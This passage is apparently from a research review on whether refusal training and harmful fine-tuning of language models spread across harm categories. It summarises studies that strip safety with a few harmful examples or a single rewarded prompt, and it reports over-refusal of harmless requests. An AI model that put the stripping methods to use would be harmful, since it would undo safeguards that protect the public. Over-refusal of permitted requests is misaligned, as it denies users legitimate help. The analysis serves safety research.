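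Shayegani and colleagues say that neither model trained on a single domain matched the coverage of the model trained on both. This is true for direct harm and social bias, but on robot safety the model trained only on direct harm had a refusal rate 14 points higher than the model trained on both. The test had 164 requests, so the choice of requests alone is unlikely to explain the gap, although each figure comes from a single training run. The combined training data added both refusals and harmless social-bias examples, and the harmless examples may have made the model more willing to answer.

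Safety training on either direct harm or social bias transferred to the other category while causing few refusals of harmless requests. After training on direct harm alone, the model refused 3.3% of harmless social-bias requests that asked for a location, up from 0.3% originally. These were ambiguous questions with added facts that identified the right person. The model could therefore tell questions that relied on a stereotype from questions that didn't, without having trained on either kind. After training on social bias alone, it refused 4.0% of harmless requests from the direct-harm set, up from 1.0%.

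Over-refusal also rose in both single-domain models, from 15.3% to 26.3% on MOSSBench, a test of harmless requests that look alarming. The study did not test harmless requests about robots, so some of the high refusal rate on robot safety could also come from excessive caution.

Shayegani and colleagues limited over-refusal by including many harmless examples in the training data. When they left those examples out and trained on both kinds of harm, the model refused at least 99.8% of harmful requests for a location in each of the three domains. It also refused every harmless social-bias request for a location and 91.3% of the requests in MOSSBench.

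### Transfer between ways of answering

Refusals carried over between kinds of harm when the form of the answer stayed the same, but they did not carry over to another form of answer, even for the same kind of harm. The researchers trained one version of the model on 20 refusals of direct-harm requests, all of which asked for an answer in words. Its refusal rate for such requests rose from 78.0% to 86.5%. But when direct-harm requests asked for a location, its refusal rate fell from 9.7% to 1.8%.

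This resembles the gap that Bianchi and colleagues found between questions and instructions, and may have a similar explanation. The original model already refused most direct-harm and social-bias requests when it answered in words, so a few dozen examples of refusing either kind may mainly have trained it to refuse when asked to mark a location too. That would still be spillover, but it would not show that training on one kind of harm had taught the model to recognize another.

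The results for answers in words are harder to explain this way, because the model could already refuse in words before this training. Training on direct harm alone still raised refusals of robot-safety requests in words from 45.7% to 89.0%. For social bias the increase was small, from 88.8% to 92.1%, but the rate was already high.

### What makes a category broad

Zou and colleagues did not measure how broad their categories were, and "broad" could mean several things. It may mean that a category contains more varied examples. The direct-harm test set covers 15 harm categories, while the social-bias training repeats one basic question about people in photographs. Variety may explain why training on direct harm transferred so much better to robot safety. But the repetitive social-bias examples still transferred well to direct harm, so good transfer did not always require varied examples.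 Neither study changed only the variety of examples while keeping their topic and number constant.

Another possible explanation is that the training examples overlap with the test requests. General harm is a catch-all category, and many of its examples could also belong under illegal activities. This could explain why training on general harm prepared the model better for illegal activities than training on illegal activities did. It would also account for some of the lopsidedness, because a general collection may contain a little cybercrime, while a cybercrime collection covers only a small part of general harm. The filter that Zou and colleagues used would not have prevented this overlap, because it compared wording and could miss a request for the same thing in different words.

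*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* used a stricter method to test transfer from one category to another. The researchers first had a language model assign every training example to all the categories it fitted. They kept only examples that belonged to the first category and not the second, checked these by hand, and removed test requests that also belonged to the first. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 training examples remained. A catch-all category might have too few examples left after this filtering, since so many of them also belong to other categories.

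Overlap between topics doesn't explain some of the other cells well. Few misinformation requests involve breaking into computers, yet the Llama model trained on misinformation had an ASR of 20.3% for cybercrime, compared with 59.0% after training on chemical and biological harm.

Broad training may teach a more general concept of harm. The transfer from direct harm to social bias fits this well, because the model still answered nearly all the harmless social-bias requests. But breadth of topic alone doesn't explain why misinformation and harassment transferred so much better than cybercrime in the circuit-breaker experiment.

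Distinctive vocabulary may partly explain the weak transfer from cybercrime. If every harmful example involves hacking, training can succeed by changing how the model represents code and computer terms, without affecting anything that hacking shares with other harms. Training on chemical harm can rely on chemistry terms in the same way. Misinformation and harassment mostly use everyday language, and the general-harm examples have no single topic, so training on them may have to use whatever makes the examples harmful. This would also explain why training on cybercrime and training on chemical and biological harm barely seemed to help each other, although both areas are technical. If so, the weak transfer from cybercrime is not strong evidence against a shared safety mechanism, since the training may not have needed to use one.

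Neither research team tested this explanation. A fairly simple test would be to add plenty of harmless programming and chemistry to the retain set, which would penalize the shortcut. If the explanation is right, the effects of narrow training should then spread further. Shayegani and colleagues included harmless examples from the same domain in each single-domain run, and the effects of most runs spread widely. But their results can't settle the question, because the model was also learning to refuse in a new form.

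## One refusal example that restores a stripped model

The few dozen refusals that Shayegani and colleagues used may have worked mainly by extending behavior their model already had. *Safety at One Shot* takes this possibility much further. The researchers stripped safety-trained models of their refusals, then trained them on a single refusal from one harm category. This restored most refusals across all the categories together. Russinovich and colleagues did roughly the reverse, removing refusals with a single training prompt.

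### One refusal from each category

The category experiment used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which originally gave no harmful answers on the test. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised its ASR to 95.2%. The researchers then tested 14 different refusals separately, each time training the stripped model on one refusal repeated ten times. Eleven of the refusals came from the 11 categories of HEx-PHI, the benchmark that also supplied the test requests. The researchers called the other three general.

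| Category of the single refusal | Topic of the refused request | ASR afterwards | Average harmfulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal (stripped model) | | 95.2% | 4.90 |
| Illegal activity | Counterfeiting | 0.6% | 1.10 |
| Privacy violation | A private person's data | 1.2% | 1.28 |
| Fraud and deception | Online scams | 3.0% | 1.36 |
| Physical harm | Bomb making | 3.3% | 1.51 |
| Child abuse content | Exploitation of minors | 3.3% | 1.62 |
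| Political campaigning | Campaign propaganda | 5.8% | 1.73 |
| Adult content | Explicit sexual content | 8.2% | 1.82 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | A speech inciting racial violence | 12.4% | 1.95 |
| Economic harm | Stock-market manipulation | 12.4% | 2.07 |
| Tailored financial advice | Investing retirement savings | 15.2% | 2.31 |
| Malware | Ransomware | 16.4% | 2.61 |
| General 1 | Bypassing security checks | 0.0% | 1.00 |
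| General 2 | Doing something harmful or illegal | 0.0% | 1.00 |
| General 3 | Causing damage | 0.3% | 1.02 |

The topics come from the sample refusals in the paper's appendix. The main text gives a different example of category-specific data, about cracking a WiFi password, so some runs may have used other topics.

The order of the results partly resembles the circuit-breaker matrix of Zou and colleagues, where general harm also spread best and cybercrime was among the weakest categories. But this experiment used only one refusal per category, so the weak result for malware may be due to that particular example. The first general refusal is also about security, which makes it closer to malware than to most other harms, and it brought the ASR down to zero.

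The wording of the refusals doesn't explain the order well either. The illegal-activity refusal mentions "illegal activities such as counterfeiting", which could apply to much of the benchmark, but the privacy refusal mentions only private information and worked almost as well. Ranking the categories would have required several refusals from each and repeated training runs.

### How much of the recovery was spillover

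HEx-PHI has 330 requests, 30 in each category. The reported ASRs fit this total, since each corresponds to a whole number of harmful answers out of 330. The stripped model gave 314 harmful answers, and the model trained on the malware refusal gave 54.

Training on the malware refusal reduced harmful answers from 314 to 54 out of 330, an ASR of 16.4%. At most 30 of the 260 harmful answers that disappeared were about malware, so at least 230 of them, or 88%, were in the ten untrained categories. If the example had restored refusals only for malware, at least 284 harmful answers would have remained, an ASR of 86%.

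The same counts give a minimum for the spillover ratio, with the ten untrained categories treated as one. If the ASR for malware fell by the full 100 points, the ASR for the other categories fell by 230 ÷ 300 = 77 points, a ratio of 0.77. If the ASR for malware fell by less, the other categories must have contributed more of the total drop, and the ratio would be higher. The minimum is 0.94 for the illegal-activity refusal, and the minimums for refusals from the other nine categories lie between these two values.

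The paper reports only pooled ASRs, so it usually doesn't show which categories recovered. For example, the 54 harmful answers left after the malware refusal could include all 30 from a single category.

The result for illegal activity is more informative because only two harmful answers remained, so no category can have had more than two. The stripped model had given 16 harmless answers in total. Even if all 16 were in one category, that category started with 14 harmful answers out of 30. Every category therefore lost at least 12 harmful answers, a drop of at least 40 percentage points. The pooled score is enough here to show that refusals returned in all 11 categories.

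The ASRs may make the weaker repairs look more complete than they were. The average harmfulness scores in the table are GPT-4 ratings, apparently for a separate set of 520 harmful requests, from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. If the model trained on the malware refusal had complied fully with 16.4% of these requests and refused the rest, its average would have been about 1.66. It was 2.61, so on this set the model either complied more often or gave many partly harmful answers.

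Because the measurements come from the end of training, the ratios also don't show whether the trained category recovered before the others.

### From one refusal to a change in the parameters

The researchers explain the recovery by the gradient of the loss on a refusal example. During training, the loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the desired answer, here the refusal. The gradient describes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. A training step uses the gradient to adjust all the parameters slightly so that the refusal becomes more likely.

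Most of a language model's parameters form large matrices, so the gradient consists of matrices too. Singular value decomposition splits each gradient matrix G into a sum of simple patterns:

G = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + ...

Each pattern has a strength σ, called its singular value, and two directions, u and v. In the usual matrix layout, v is a direction in the layer's input and u is a direction in its output. If training changes the matrix by one such pattern, the output shifts along u, but only when the input has a component along v.

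The researchers then calculated how much of the gradient's energy, the sum of the squared singular values, lies in the k strongest patterns:

energy share = (σ₁² + ... + σₖ²) ÷ (sum of all σ²)

If a gradient had only three patterns, with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the first would hold 9 ÷ (9 + 1 + 1) = 82% of the energy. A gradient with most of its energy in a few patterns is approximately low-rank. For Llama 3.1 8B, the 20 strongest patterns held 92% of the safety gradient's energy, although the model's matrices are large enough for thousands of patterns. The share was 86% for Llama 2, 94% for Mistral and 95% for Qwen.

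The researchers then compared the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient of their full set of 256 refusals across 11 categories. They measured how much the two gradients' output directions overlap, from 0 (all at right angles) to 1 (the same set of directions). The overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 for the three general refusals on four models. They concluded that different refusals push a model in almost the same direction, so one general refusal can replace the whole set.

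They also tested this by moving the parameters directly along only the strongest patterns of the refusal's gradient, instead of training on the refusal. According to the main text, 20 patterns were enough to restore safety, while according to the appendix, refusals were nearly back to normal with 50. Both numbers are small, and this test shows more than the energy shares do because a change confined to these patterns restored refusals by itself.

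The last part of the explanation is that the main safety directions are nearly opposite to the gradients of harmful training, so a small amount of safety training can cancel it. *Safety at One Shot* gives no measurement for this claim. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, a later study by largely the same group, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked the cosine similarity between safety gradients and the gradients of harmful, maths and code training. They call the correlation between safety and harmful training strongly negative, but they also describe the similarity as oscillating around zero and frequently dropping below it. Exactly opposite gradients would have a similarity of −1, and unrelated gradients in a model with billions of parameters would usually have a similarity close to zero. "Nearly opposite" therefore seems too strong, at least for the whole of training.

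Some conflict between safety training and harmful training is also unavoidable. If training makes a model more likely to begin its answer to a request with "Sorry", every other opening becomes less likely, including those of harmful answers. The two kinds of training would conflict in this way on the same request even if refusals in different categories had nothing else in common.

The paper includes a proof that the number of training steps needed need not grow with the size of the model. The number depends mainly on the effective rank r, roughly how many directions matter to the curvature of the loss:

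steps ≈ r × (ℓ ÷ μ) × log(starting loss gap ÷ target loss gap)

Here ℓ is an upper bound on the loss's curvature, and μ measures how steep the loss remains away from its minimum. The proof agrees with the experiments, in which versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all recovered within ten passes over the refusal, as did models stripped with 10, 100 or 1,000 harmful examples. But the researchers assume a low effective rank based on the singular values, without deriving it. The proof also covers only how fast the model learns the refusal it is training on. A model could learn that refusal perfectly and still comply with every other harmful request, so the proof doesn't explain why refusal spills over to other requests.

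### Whether low rank is particular to safety

A low-rank gradient would be weak evidence for a safety mechanism if other kinds of training data also produced one. Zhang and colleagues compared refusals with solutions to maths problems and with database queries. The table shows how much of the energy the 20 strongest patterns held.

| Model | Refusals | Maths | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 60% | 50% |
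| Mistral 7B | 94% | 65% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95% | 52% | 62% |

The difference is large on all three models, but safety may not be the reason for it. Each token (a word or part of a word) in an example adds at most one pattern to the gradient of a matrix, so a short exchange always has a low-rank gradient. Length can't be the whole explanation, because database queries are often short too, and the 100 strongest patterns held only 95% to 98% of the energy for refusals. A single short exchange would reach 100% with fewer than 100 patterns, so the researchers probably measured longer examples or several at once.

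Repetition is a more likely explanation. Refusals tend to begin with the same few phrases and make the same point, while maths solutions and queries differ from one problem to the next. A useful control would be a set of harmless requests that all receive nearly the same short answer. If their gradients were equally low-rank, the finding would reflect uniform answers more than safety.

The overlap measurements have a similar weakness. They compare only the output directions, and two refusals could share those just because both make the model begin with an apology. The input directions matter more for spillover, since they determine which requests the change affects. The researchers also report overlaps only for the three general refusals. If the malware refusal overlapped less with the full set than the illegal-activity refusal did, that would help explain why it restored fewer refusals.

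Zhang and colleagues did break some results down by category for a different method, which used a refusal to protect a model during fine-tuning on other data. At each training step, they compared the update from the user's data with the gradient of the refusal. If the two conflicted, they removed the part of the update along the refusal's strongest directions. With this protection, training on the harmful dataset alone raised the ASR of Llama 3.1 8B from 1.5% to 1.9%, compared with 95.5% without it.

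With this method, a refusal from a single category usually kept the ASR in that category near zero but did not always protect the others. General refusals protected a wide range of categories, about as well as an average over 64 varied refusals. These results fit a mixture of shared and category-specific directions better than a single direction common to all refusals. Training on a refusal may restore other categories more easily than this filter protects them. The filter only blocks certain changes, so harmful training can still work through others, while training on a refusal makes refusals more likely.

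*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) challenges the idea that these directions are specific to safety. In that study, the directions that strongly affected behavior increased both usefulness and harmfulness, and harmful and useful prompts activated overlapping regions inside the models. This is compatible with a low-rank repair, since a small number of directions could be enough to restore refusals while also serving other purposes. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, blocking 10 to 20 directions barely affected how well the model learned maths, but blocking 100 or more clearly reduced its accuracy. So if refusals in different harm categories do share mechanisms, the model may also use those mechanisms for ordinary tasks.

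### What remained of the original safety training

Every model in the experiments had some safety training before the researchers stripped it. The table shows the results for each model after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples and then on the selected refusal.

| Model | Original ASR | After harmful fine-tuning | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0% | 95.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
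| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% (ten refusals) |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the GPT-4.1 result isn't strictly a one-example result.

Mistral's and Qwen's ASRs fell only slightly below their original levels, which suggests that the refusal example mostly restored what each model had learned earlier. If one refusal could teach a model to turn down harmful requests in general, their ASRs might have fallen to zero as well.

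Training on more harmful examples made little difference to the repair. With 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, the ASRs after repair were 0.0% for Llama 3.1, 17.0% for Mistral and 10.6% for Qwen. This suggests that harmful training had not erased the refusals, since ten times as much of it should then have made them harder to restore. The repair also worked when the harmful data included a harmful answer to the question used in the refusal example. These models were repaired with one refusal example, whereas Bianchi and colleagues needed hundreds of examples to make pretrained models substantially safer.

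However, a model's ASR can fall below its original level. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral on maths with their protective method, its ASR dropped from 23.6% to 1.8%. Their method keeps updates from the maths data that happen to agree with the refusal's gradient, and they attribute such improvements to these updates.

The repair also drew on more information than a single example contains. The researchers selected their main example from the 256 refusals with an optimization procedure, which searched for one that would make the repaired model respond to harmful requests like the original safe model and to ordinary tasks like the fine-tuned one. The selection therefore used the original model's behavior, which may have helped bring the repaired models back near their original levels.

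Still, the choice of example seems to matter less than this procedure suggests. All three general refusals worked almost perfectly on Llama 2, and so did examples selected from three other safety datasets. The category results suggest that an arbitrary refusal would usually work well but would sometimes leave a noticeable number of harmful answers.

One example from the other datasets pairs the request "Tell me something bad" with the answer "I don't understand what you're asking for". Training on this exchange lowered both Llama models' ASR to 0.0%, although the answer expresses confusion and doesn't mention harm. The researchers argue that the meaning of a refusal matters rather than its wording. This example suggests another explanation, that almost any unhelpful answer to a vaguely bad request can restore refusals a model has already learned.

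*Panacea* reports that adding purely random changes to the parameters of a harmfully fine-tuned model can also undo its harmful behavior, without any refusal examples, though the model gets somewhat worse at the task it had learned. Harmful fine-tuning may therefore leave a model in a fragile state that many kinds of disturbance can reverse. The refusal example was more precise, because it left performance on the task almost unchanged. But if random changes can have a similar effect, the recovery alone is weaker evidence that one refusal acted on a mechanism shared by all the categories.

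Wang argues more directly in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs* that later training hides a model's safety mechanisms without erasing them. In models with extra training in reasoning, removing neurons linked to reasoning greatly reduced harmful answers, while removing random neurons had no effect. The second result seems to conflict with the result for random changes in *Panacea*, but the two studies used different kinds of training and altered the models differently. Both studies fit the view that safety training can survive in a model with a high ASR.

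The missing experiment is to use the same refusal example on a model that never had safety training, such as the pretrained model that Del Pinal and colleagues fine-tuned only to be helpful. If its ASR stayed high, the single example would be restoring old refusals rather than creating new ones. If its ASR fell to nearly zero in every category, that would greatly strengthen the case for a broad mechanism that one refusal can activate.

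### Possible over-refusal

The repaired models kept their general abilities. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on database queries raised its ASR to 15.4%. The model scored 99.4 on the database task both before and after the repair, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed only from 45.78 to 45.76. These tests don't measure over-refusal, and the evaluation did not include XSTest or a similar benchmark that does.

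Their appendix gives some reason for concern that the directions that restore refusals of harmful requests could also cause refusals of harmless ones. The researchers changed the parameters directly along these safety directions and varied the strength of the change. The attack success rate stayed relatively high at low strengths and dropped sharply above 0.8. Above 1.2, the model began to reject harmless requests excessively and its performance on the task fell quickly. The margin between the two effects was small, and the researchers recommend a strength between 1.0 and 1.2. They tested only the direct change, so this does not show that training on one refusal has the same effect.

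The repaired models also ended at or below their original ASRs, so they were, if anything, more cautious than before. The main refusal example is an apology and a brief instruction to follow security guidelines, with no real reason for refusing. Kim and Kim found that such stock refusals caused far more over-refusal than reasons alone, although they used hundreds of examples. If a single example has the same effect, part of the minimum spillover ratio of 0.77 to 0.94 reflects general caution. Testing the original and repaired models on XSTest would show how large that part could be.

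## The first harmful fine-tuning studies and their one held-out category

The models that researchers repaired with a single refusal had stopped refusing after fine-tuning on a small set of harmful examples. Two studies from 2023 had already shown how easily this happens. Both teams trained their models on several kinds of harm at once, so their results don't prove that compliance spreads from one kind of harm to all the others. Only one team also tested a category missing from its training data, copyright, and that result is harder to interpret than it looks.

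### Ten examples and 11 categories

Qi and colleagues compared training on 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples. The table shows the share of the 330 HEx-PHI requests for which GPT-4 gave the model's answer the highest harmfulness rating.

| Harmful examples in training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

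Ten examples had nearly the full effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo and more than half of it on Llama. After 100 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo still scored 7.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, compared with 8.00 before, so the training had not simply broken the model.

The paper concludes that the fine-tuned models would probably fulfill any unseen harmful instruction. "Unseen" describes the instructions, not their categories. The researchers drew both their training examples and part of HEx-PHI from the Anthropic red-teaming collection, which Bianchi and colleagues also used. Si and colleagues found seven groups of harm in that collection, so a sample of 100 examples almost certainly included many kinds of harm.

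Qi and colleagues present their results for each category as radar charts of the average harmfulness score, which runs from 1 to 5. The overall averages show that harmfulness rose in all 11 categories for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on 100 examples, its average was 4.82, so the 330 answers together fell about 59 points short of the maximum. Even if a single category of 30 requests accounted for the whole shortfall, that category would still have averaged about 3.0. Before training, the overall average was 1.13, so by the same reasoning no category could have averaged more than about 2.5. The same calculation can't show that every category rose for Llama, because its average of 4.54 would be possible even if one category hadn't changed at all.

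The run with ten examples is better evidence of spillover than the run with 100, because ten examples can't cover all 11 categories unless some belong to more than one. If each example had been equally likely to fall in any category, the ten would have covered about seven categories and missed four. After fine-tuning on the ten examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave 293 answers with the highest harmfulness rating and 37 without it. Even if all 37 were in the four missed categories, which contain 120 requests, the other 83 requests in those categories (69%) got answers with the highest rating.

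This depends on a guess about the training sample. The guess is reasonable, since none of Si and colleagues' seven groups corresponds to malware or tailored financial advice, and such examples may have been rare in the collection. But if the sample missed only one category, the 37 other answers could include all 30 from that category, and there might have been no spillover. Some spillover probably occurred, but nobody can measure it from the published totals.

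Qi and colleagues also added refusals from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset to the 100 harmful examples for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gives a rough comparison of the two kinds of training. With ten refusals, 72.1% of answers received the highest harmfulness rating, and with 100 refusals only 23.0% did. An equal number of refusals prevented about three quarters of the increase. But the model could already refuse, so the added examples only had to preserve that ability. Both sets of examples also came from the same red-teaming collection, so the result doesn't show whether refusals in one category could have protected another.

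### Copyright as a held-out category

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, came closer to testing spillover. They trained the model on synthetic harmful instructions and answers, which they did not publish because of the risk of misuse. They then tested it on their own benchmark of 783 questions in seven categories: hate, harassment, illegal acts, homicide, misinformation, hacking and a miscellaneous group with many questions about weapons.

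The original model refused 744 of these questions, and the fine-tuned model refused five, with no more than two in any category. As in the study by Qi and colleagues, the model kept its general abilities, scoring 0.62 on MMLU before the training and 0.63 after it.

After the fine-tuning, the researchers added 103 questions about copyright, which the training data had not covered. They report that the fine-tuned model refused 1.9% of all 886 questions. The only number of refusals that rounds to 1.9% is 17 (17 ÷ 886 = 1.92%). Five of these were in the seven trained categories, so the other 12 were to copyright questions.

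| Test questions | Number | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trained categories | 783 | 744 (95.0%) | 5 (0.6%) |
| Copyright | 103 | Not stated | 12 (11.7%, derived) |
| All eight | 886 | Not stated | 17 (1.9%) |

Lermen and colleagues say that the loss of refusals generalized to copyright, and a final refusal rate of 12% makes this plausible. But the size of the effect depends on how often the original model refused the copyright questions. If it refused 95% of them, as in the other categories, the rate fell by 83 points, compared with 94 points in the trained categories, which would be a spillover ratio of 0.88. The ratio would be 0.41 if the original model refused half of them, and 0.09 if it refused 20%.

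A low starting rate is quite possible, because the researchers describe many of the copyright questions as relatively benign. Some only ask for information about copyrighted works. If the original model refused such a question, it was over-refusing, and answering it after fine-tuning would not be a loss of safety. A test of harmful spillover needs questions that the model should refuse and did refuse before fine-tuning.

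The 12 remaining refusals are also ambiguous. The refusal rate for copyright, 11.7%, is well above the 0.6% in the trained categories. Its standard error is only about three points, although this is probably too low because GPT-4 wrote the benchmark's questions in groups of ten similar variants. The gap could mean that compliance spread incompletely to copyright, or that the model could not supply some of the requested text. One question asks for the full text of a newspaper article, and a model may reply that it cannot provide the article because it never memorized it. The researchers counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, and a person then read all 886 answers and added any refusals the search had missed. This procedure could count an admission of inability as a refusal, or an answer that begins by refusing and then complies.

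Copyright also differs from the trained categories in the kind of harm. It concerns an owner's rights rather than violence, hatred or crime against a victim, and a developer may have taught the model to protect those rights differently. If so, a large drop in copyright refusals would be strong evidence that the effect of harmful fine-tuning spreads broadly, since it would have reached a distant category, but a small drop would be weak evidence against a shared mechanism for the other harms. Zou and colleagues left copyright out of their transfer matrix, so their results don't show how close it is to the other categories.

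Finally, the researchers trained the model on seven categories and tested it on an eighth, copyright. In a transfer matrix, this result would belong in a row labeled "everything except copyright". It can show that training on a broad mixture of harms affects a category outside the mixture, but not whether hacking alone would have had the same effect or whether one of the seven categories caused most of it.

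### Why mixed data can't show a shared mechanism

Suppose that one model has a single mechanism behind all its refusals, while another has a separate mechanism for each of 11 categories. If both train on harmful examples from all 11, both may end up complying with everything. In the model with a single mechanism, that mechanism has failed. In the other model, the training has disabled 11 mechanisms one by one. The test results look the same, so they don't help to distinguish the models. This can be written as a ratio:

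strength of evidence = probability of the result if the mechanism is shared ÷ probability of the result if the mechanisms are separate

If a model loses refusals in every category after mixed training, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the result favors neither hypothesis. Training on fraud alone would be more informative. The model should then lose refusals in every category if they share one mechanism, but only for fraud if the mechanisms are separate, so a loss in every category would strongly favor a shared mechanism.

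Qi and colleagues used few examples, which makes separate mechanisms somewhat less plausible, because each would have to fail after very little training. But this is evidence against separate mechanisms only if one example per category is too few to disable one, and data that mixes categories can't test this.

A useful control would be a transfer matrix for harmful fine-tuning, with equally large training sets for each category and a mixed set of the same size to test whether variety adds to the effect. The researchers would also have to remove examples that belong to more than one category, but this need not shrink the sets much. When Del Pinal and colleagues screened their narrow training sets for the held-out category, they removed only two of 700 harassment requests and none of 700 requests about illegal acts. Categories such as fraud and economic harm would probably overlap far more.

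The control needs harmless training data too, since Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction data alone raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 5.5% to 31.8%. Subtracting this effect gives a fairer measure:

net spillover ratio = (rise in the untrained category − its rise after harmless training) ÷ (rise in the trained category − its rise after harmless training)

Suppose training on fraud raises the ASR for fraud by 80 points and for hate speech by 40. The ordinary spillover ratio is 40 ÷ 80 = 0.50. If harmless training of the same length raises both by 20 points, the net ratio is (40 − 20) ÷ (80 − 20) = 0.33. The harmful content of the examples would then have raised the ASR for hate speech a third as much as for fraud, and the other 20 points of the hate speech increase would have happened with harmless training too.

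### What later studies have added

Most later experiments have kept the mixed design. Other researchers could not easily check the categories in the original data, because Qi and colleagues did not initially release their harmful examples. *No Two Devils Alike* (2024) gives this as its reason for collecting ten new examples. *Representation Noising* (2024) used 100 examples from BeaverTails, another mixed dataset, because it also lacked access to an earlier team's harmful data. A set of 100 examples credited to Qi and colleagues has since become available, and *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* still pairs it with the 11 categories of HEx-PHI.

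In some studies the training and test data are even closer. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) trained on 6,000 examples from one part of BeaverTails and tested on 64 questions at a time from another part, so the test questions were new to the model but came from the same categories. *Token Buncher* (2025) avoided the BeaverTails test set for this reason and used HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two other sets of harmful requests. This is a better test of whether compliance extends to requests from a new source, but it doesn't test new categories, because the benchmarks cover many of the same harms.

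Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, fine-tuned five models on 300 examples from HEx-PHI and tested them mainly on the same benchmark. The attack success rate rose from less than 9% to between 96% and 98% on every model. They found uniformly high harmfulness in nearly all categories, as expected after training on the whole benchmark. On a scale from 0 to 1, the fine-tuned models had an average harm score of 0.83 on HEx-PHI, 0.85 on HarmBench and 0.75 on SORRY-Bench, but only 0.41 on BeaverTails. The lower scores might come from harms missing from HEx-PHI or from milder questions. The comparison does not include the original models, so it can't show how much fine-tuning changed the score on each benchmark.

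*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* seems to contain the closest supervised experiment to a single-category test. In it, general harmful data weakened a coding model's refusals more than either of two cyber datasets did. After the general training, attack success rates on three tests of harmful coding were between 92% and 98%, so code-specific examples were unnecessary. But a general dataset mixes categories by design and may include hacking, so this result resembles the earlier mixed experiments.

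Spillover from cyber harms to other categories would be more informative. The same researchers gave 110 HarmBench requests to the model trained on one of the cyber datasets. In 83 cases, it began with a refusal but then produced harmful content. A search for refusal phrases could have counted many of these answers as safe. Some of them may be spillover, but the total does not separate cybercrime from the other categories, and there is no rate from before the fine-tuning to compare it with.

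No supervised fine-tuning study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained on one harm category at a time and reported the change in every other category. Kabir and Tiganj (2026), in *Behind Harmful Compliance*, trained on single categories with reinforcement learning, and harmful compliance spread broadly, with privacy as the main exception. For supervised fine-tuning, they used 64 requests sampled at random from a broad benchmark, so they had no single-category supervised results to compare with the reinforcement learning results.

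The reinforcement-learning result can't simply replace the missing supervised single-category result, because the two methods changed the models differently. On ARC-Easy, a test of simple science questions, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 73.9 to 42.4 after supervised harmful fine-tuning but only to 69.7 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on one category might therefore weaken refusals in others partly by damaging the model more generally. A single-category experiment would have to measure general abilities as well as refusals to distinguish this damage from spillover through a shared safety mechanism.

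## One training prompt and 44 harm categories

The strongest single-category result also comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for its own answers instead of copying answers from a dataset. Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft rewarded models for complying with a single, fairly mild request for misinformation. The models then complied with nearly every kind of harmful request in SORRY-Bench.

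Microsoft notes in its summary of the study that the request doesn't mention violence, illegal activity or explicit content. The training data therefore included none of those harms, which would be hard to guarantee with a mixed dataset of even ten examples.

### Fifteen models

The team repeated the experiment on 15 open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The models' average ASR on SORRY-Bench rose from 43% to 92%. The table shows seven of the models. AdvBench is a set of 520 plainly harmful requests, and IFEval tests how well a model follows precise instructions on harmless tasks.

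| Model | SORRY-Bench ASR | AdvBench ASR | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13.2% to 93.0% | 0.2% to 93.7% | 68.8 to 56.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11.4% to 83.9% | 0.6% to 89.0% | 55.6 to 55.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.4% to 97.5% | 5.0% to 95.0% | 74.9 to 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37.3% to 76.4% | 4.8% to 82.9% | 78.6 to 75.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 47.0% to 96.8% | 3.1% to 97.1% | 81.0 to 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 69.8% to 96.8% | 49.6% to 80.8% | 58.6 to 25.0 |
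| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 77.7% to 95.9% | 55.2% to 81.5% | 54.9 to 54.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had the largest rise on SORRY-Bench. Some of the others refused few of the benchmark's requests even before training, partly because it includes requests for legal and medical advice, so their scores had less room to rise. The change is clearer on AdvBench, where 11 of the 15 models started with an ASR of 7% or less and all 15 ended above 78%.

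In at least two models, compliance spread without much loss of general ability. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B lost about one point or less on IFEval, and their scores on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, changed by no more than 0.1 points. Broad damage could have produced some of the compliance in other models. IFEval scores fell by at least ten points in seven of the 15 models, and DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B lost more than half of its score.

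A high ASR can include answers that would only partly help someone with harmful aims. StrongREJECT, one of the other benchmarks, grades how far an answer complies on a scale from 0 to 100, instead of only counting it as harmful or not. The altered models averaged between 46 and 72. GPT-OSS-20B had the lowest average, 46, despite an ASR of 96% on HarmBench, so some of its answers were probably only partial help.

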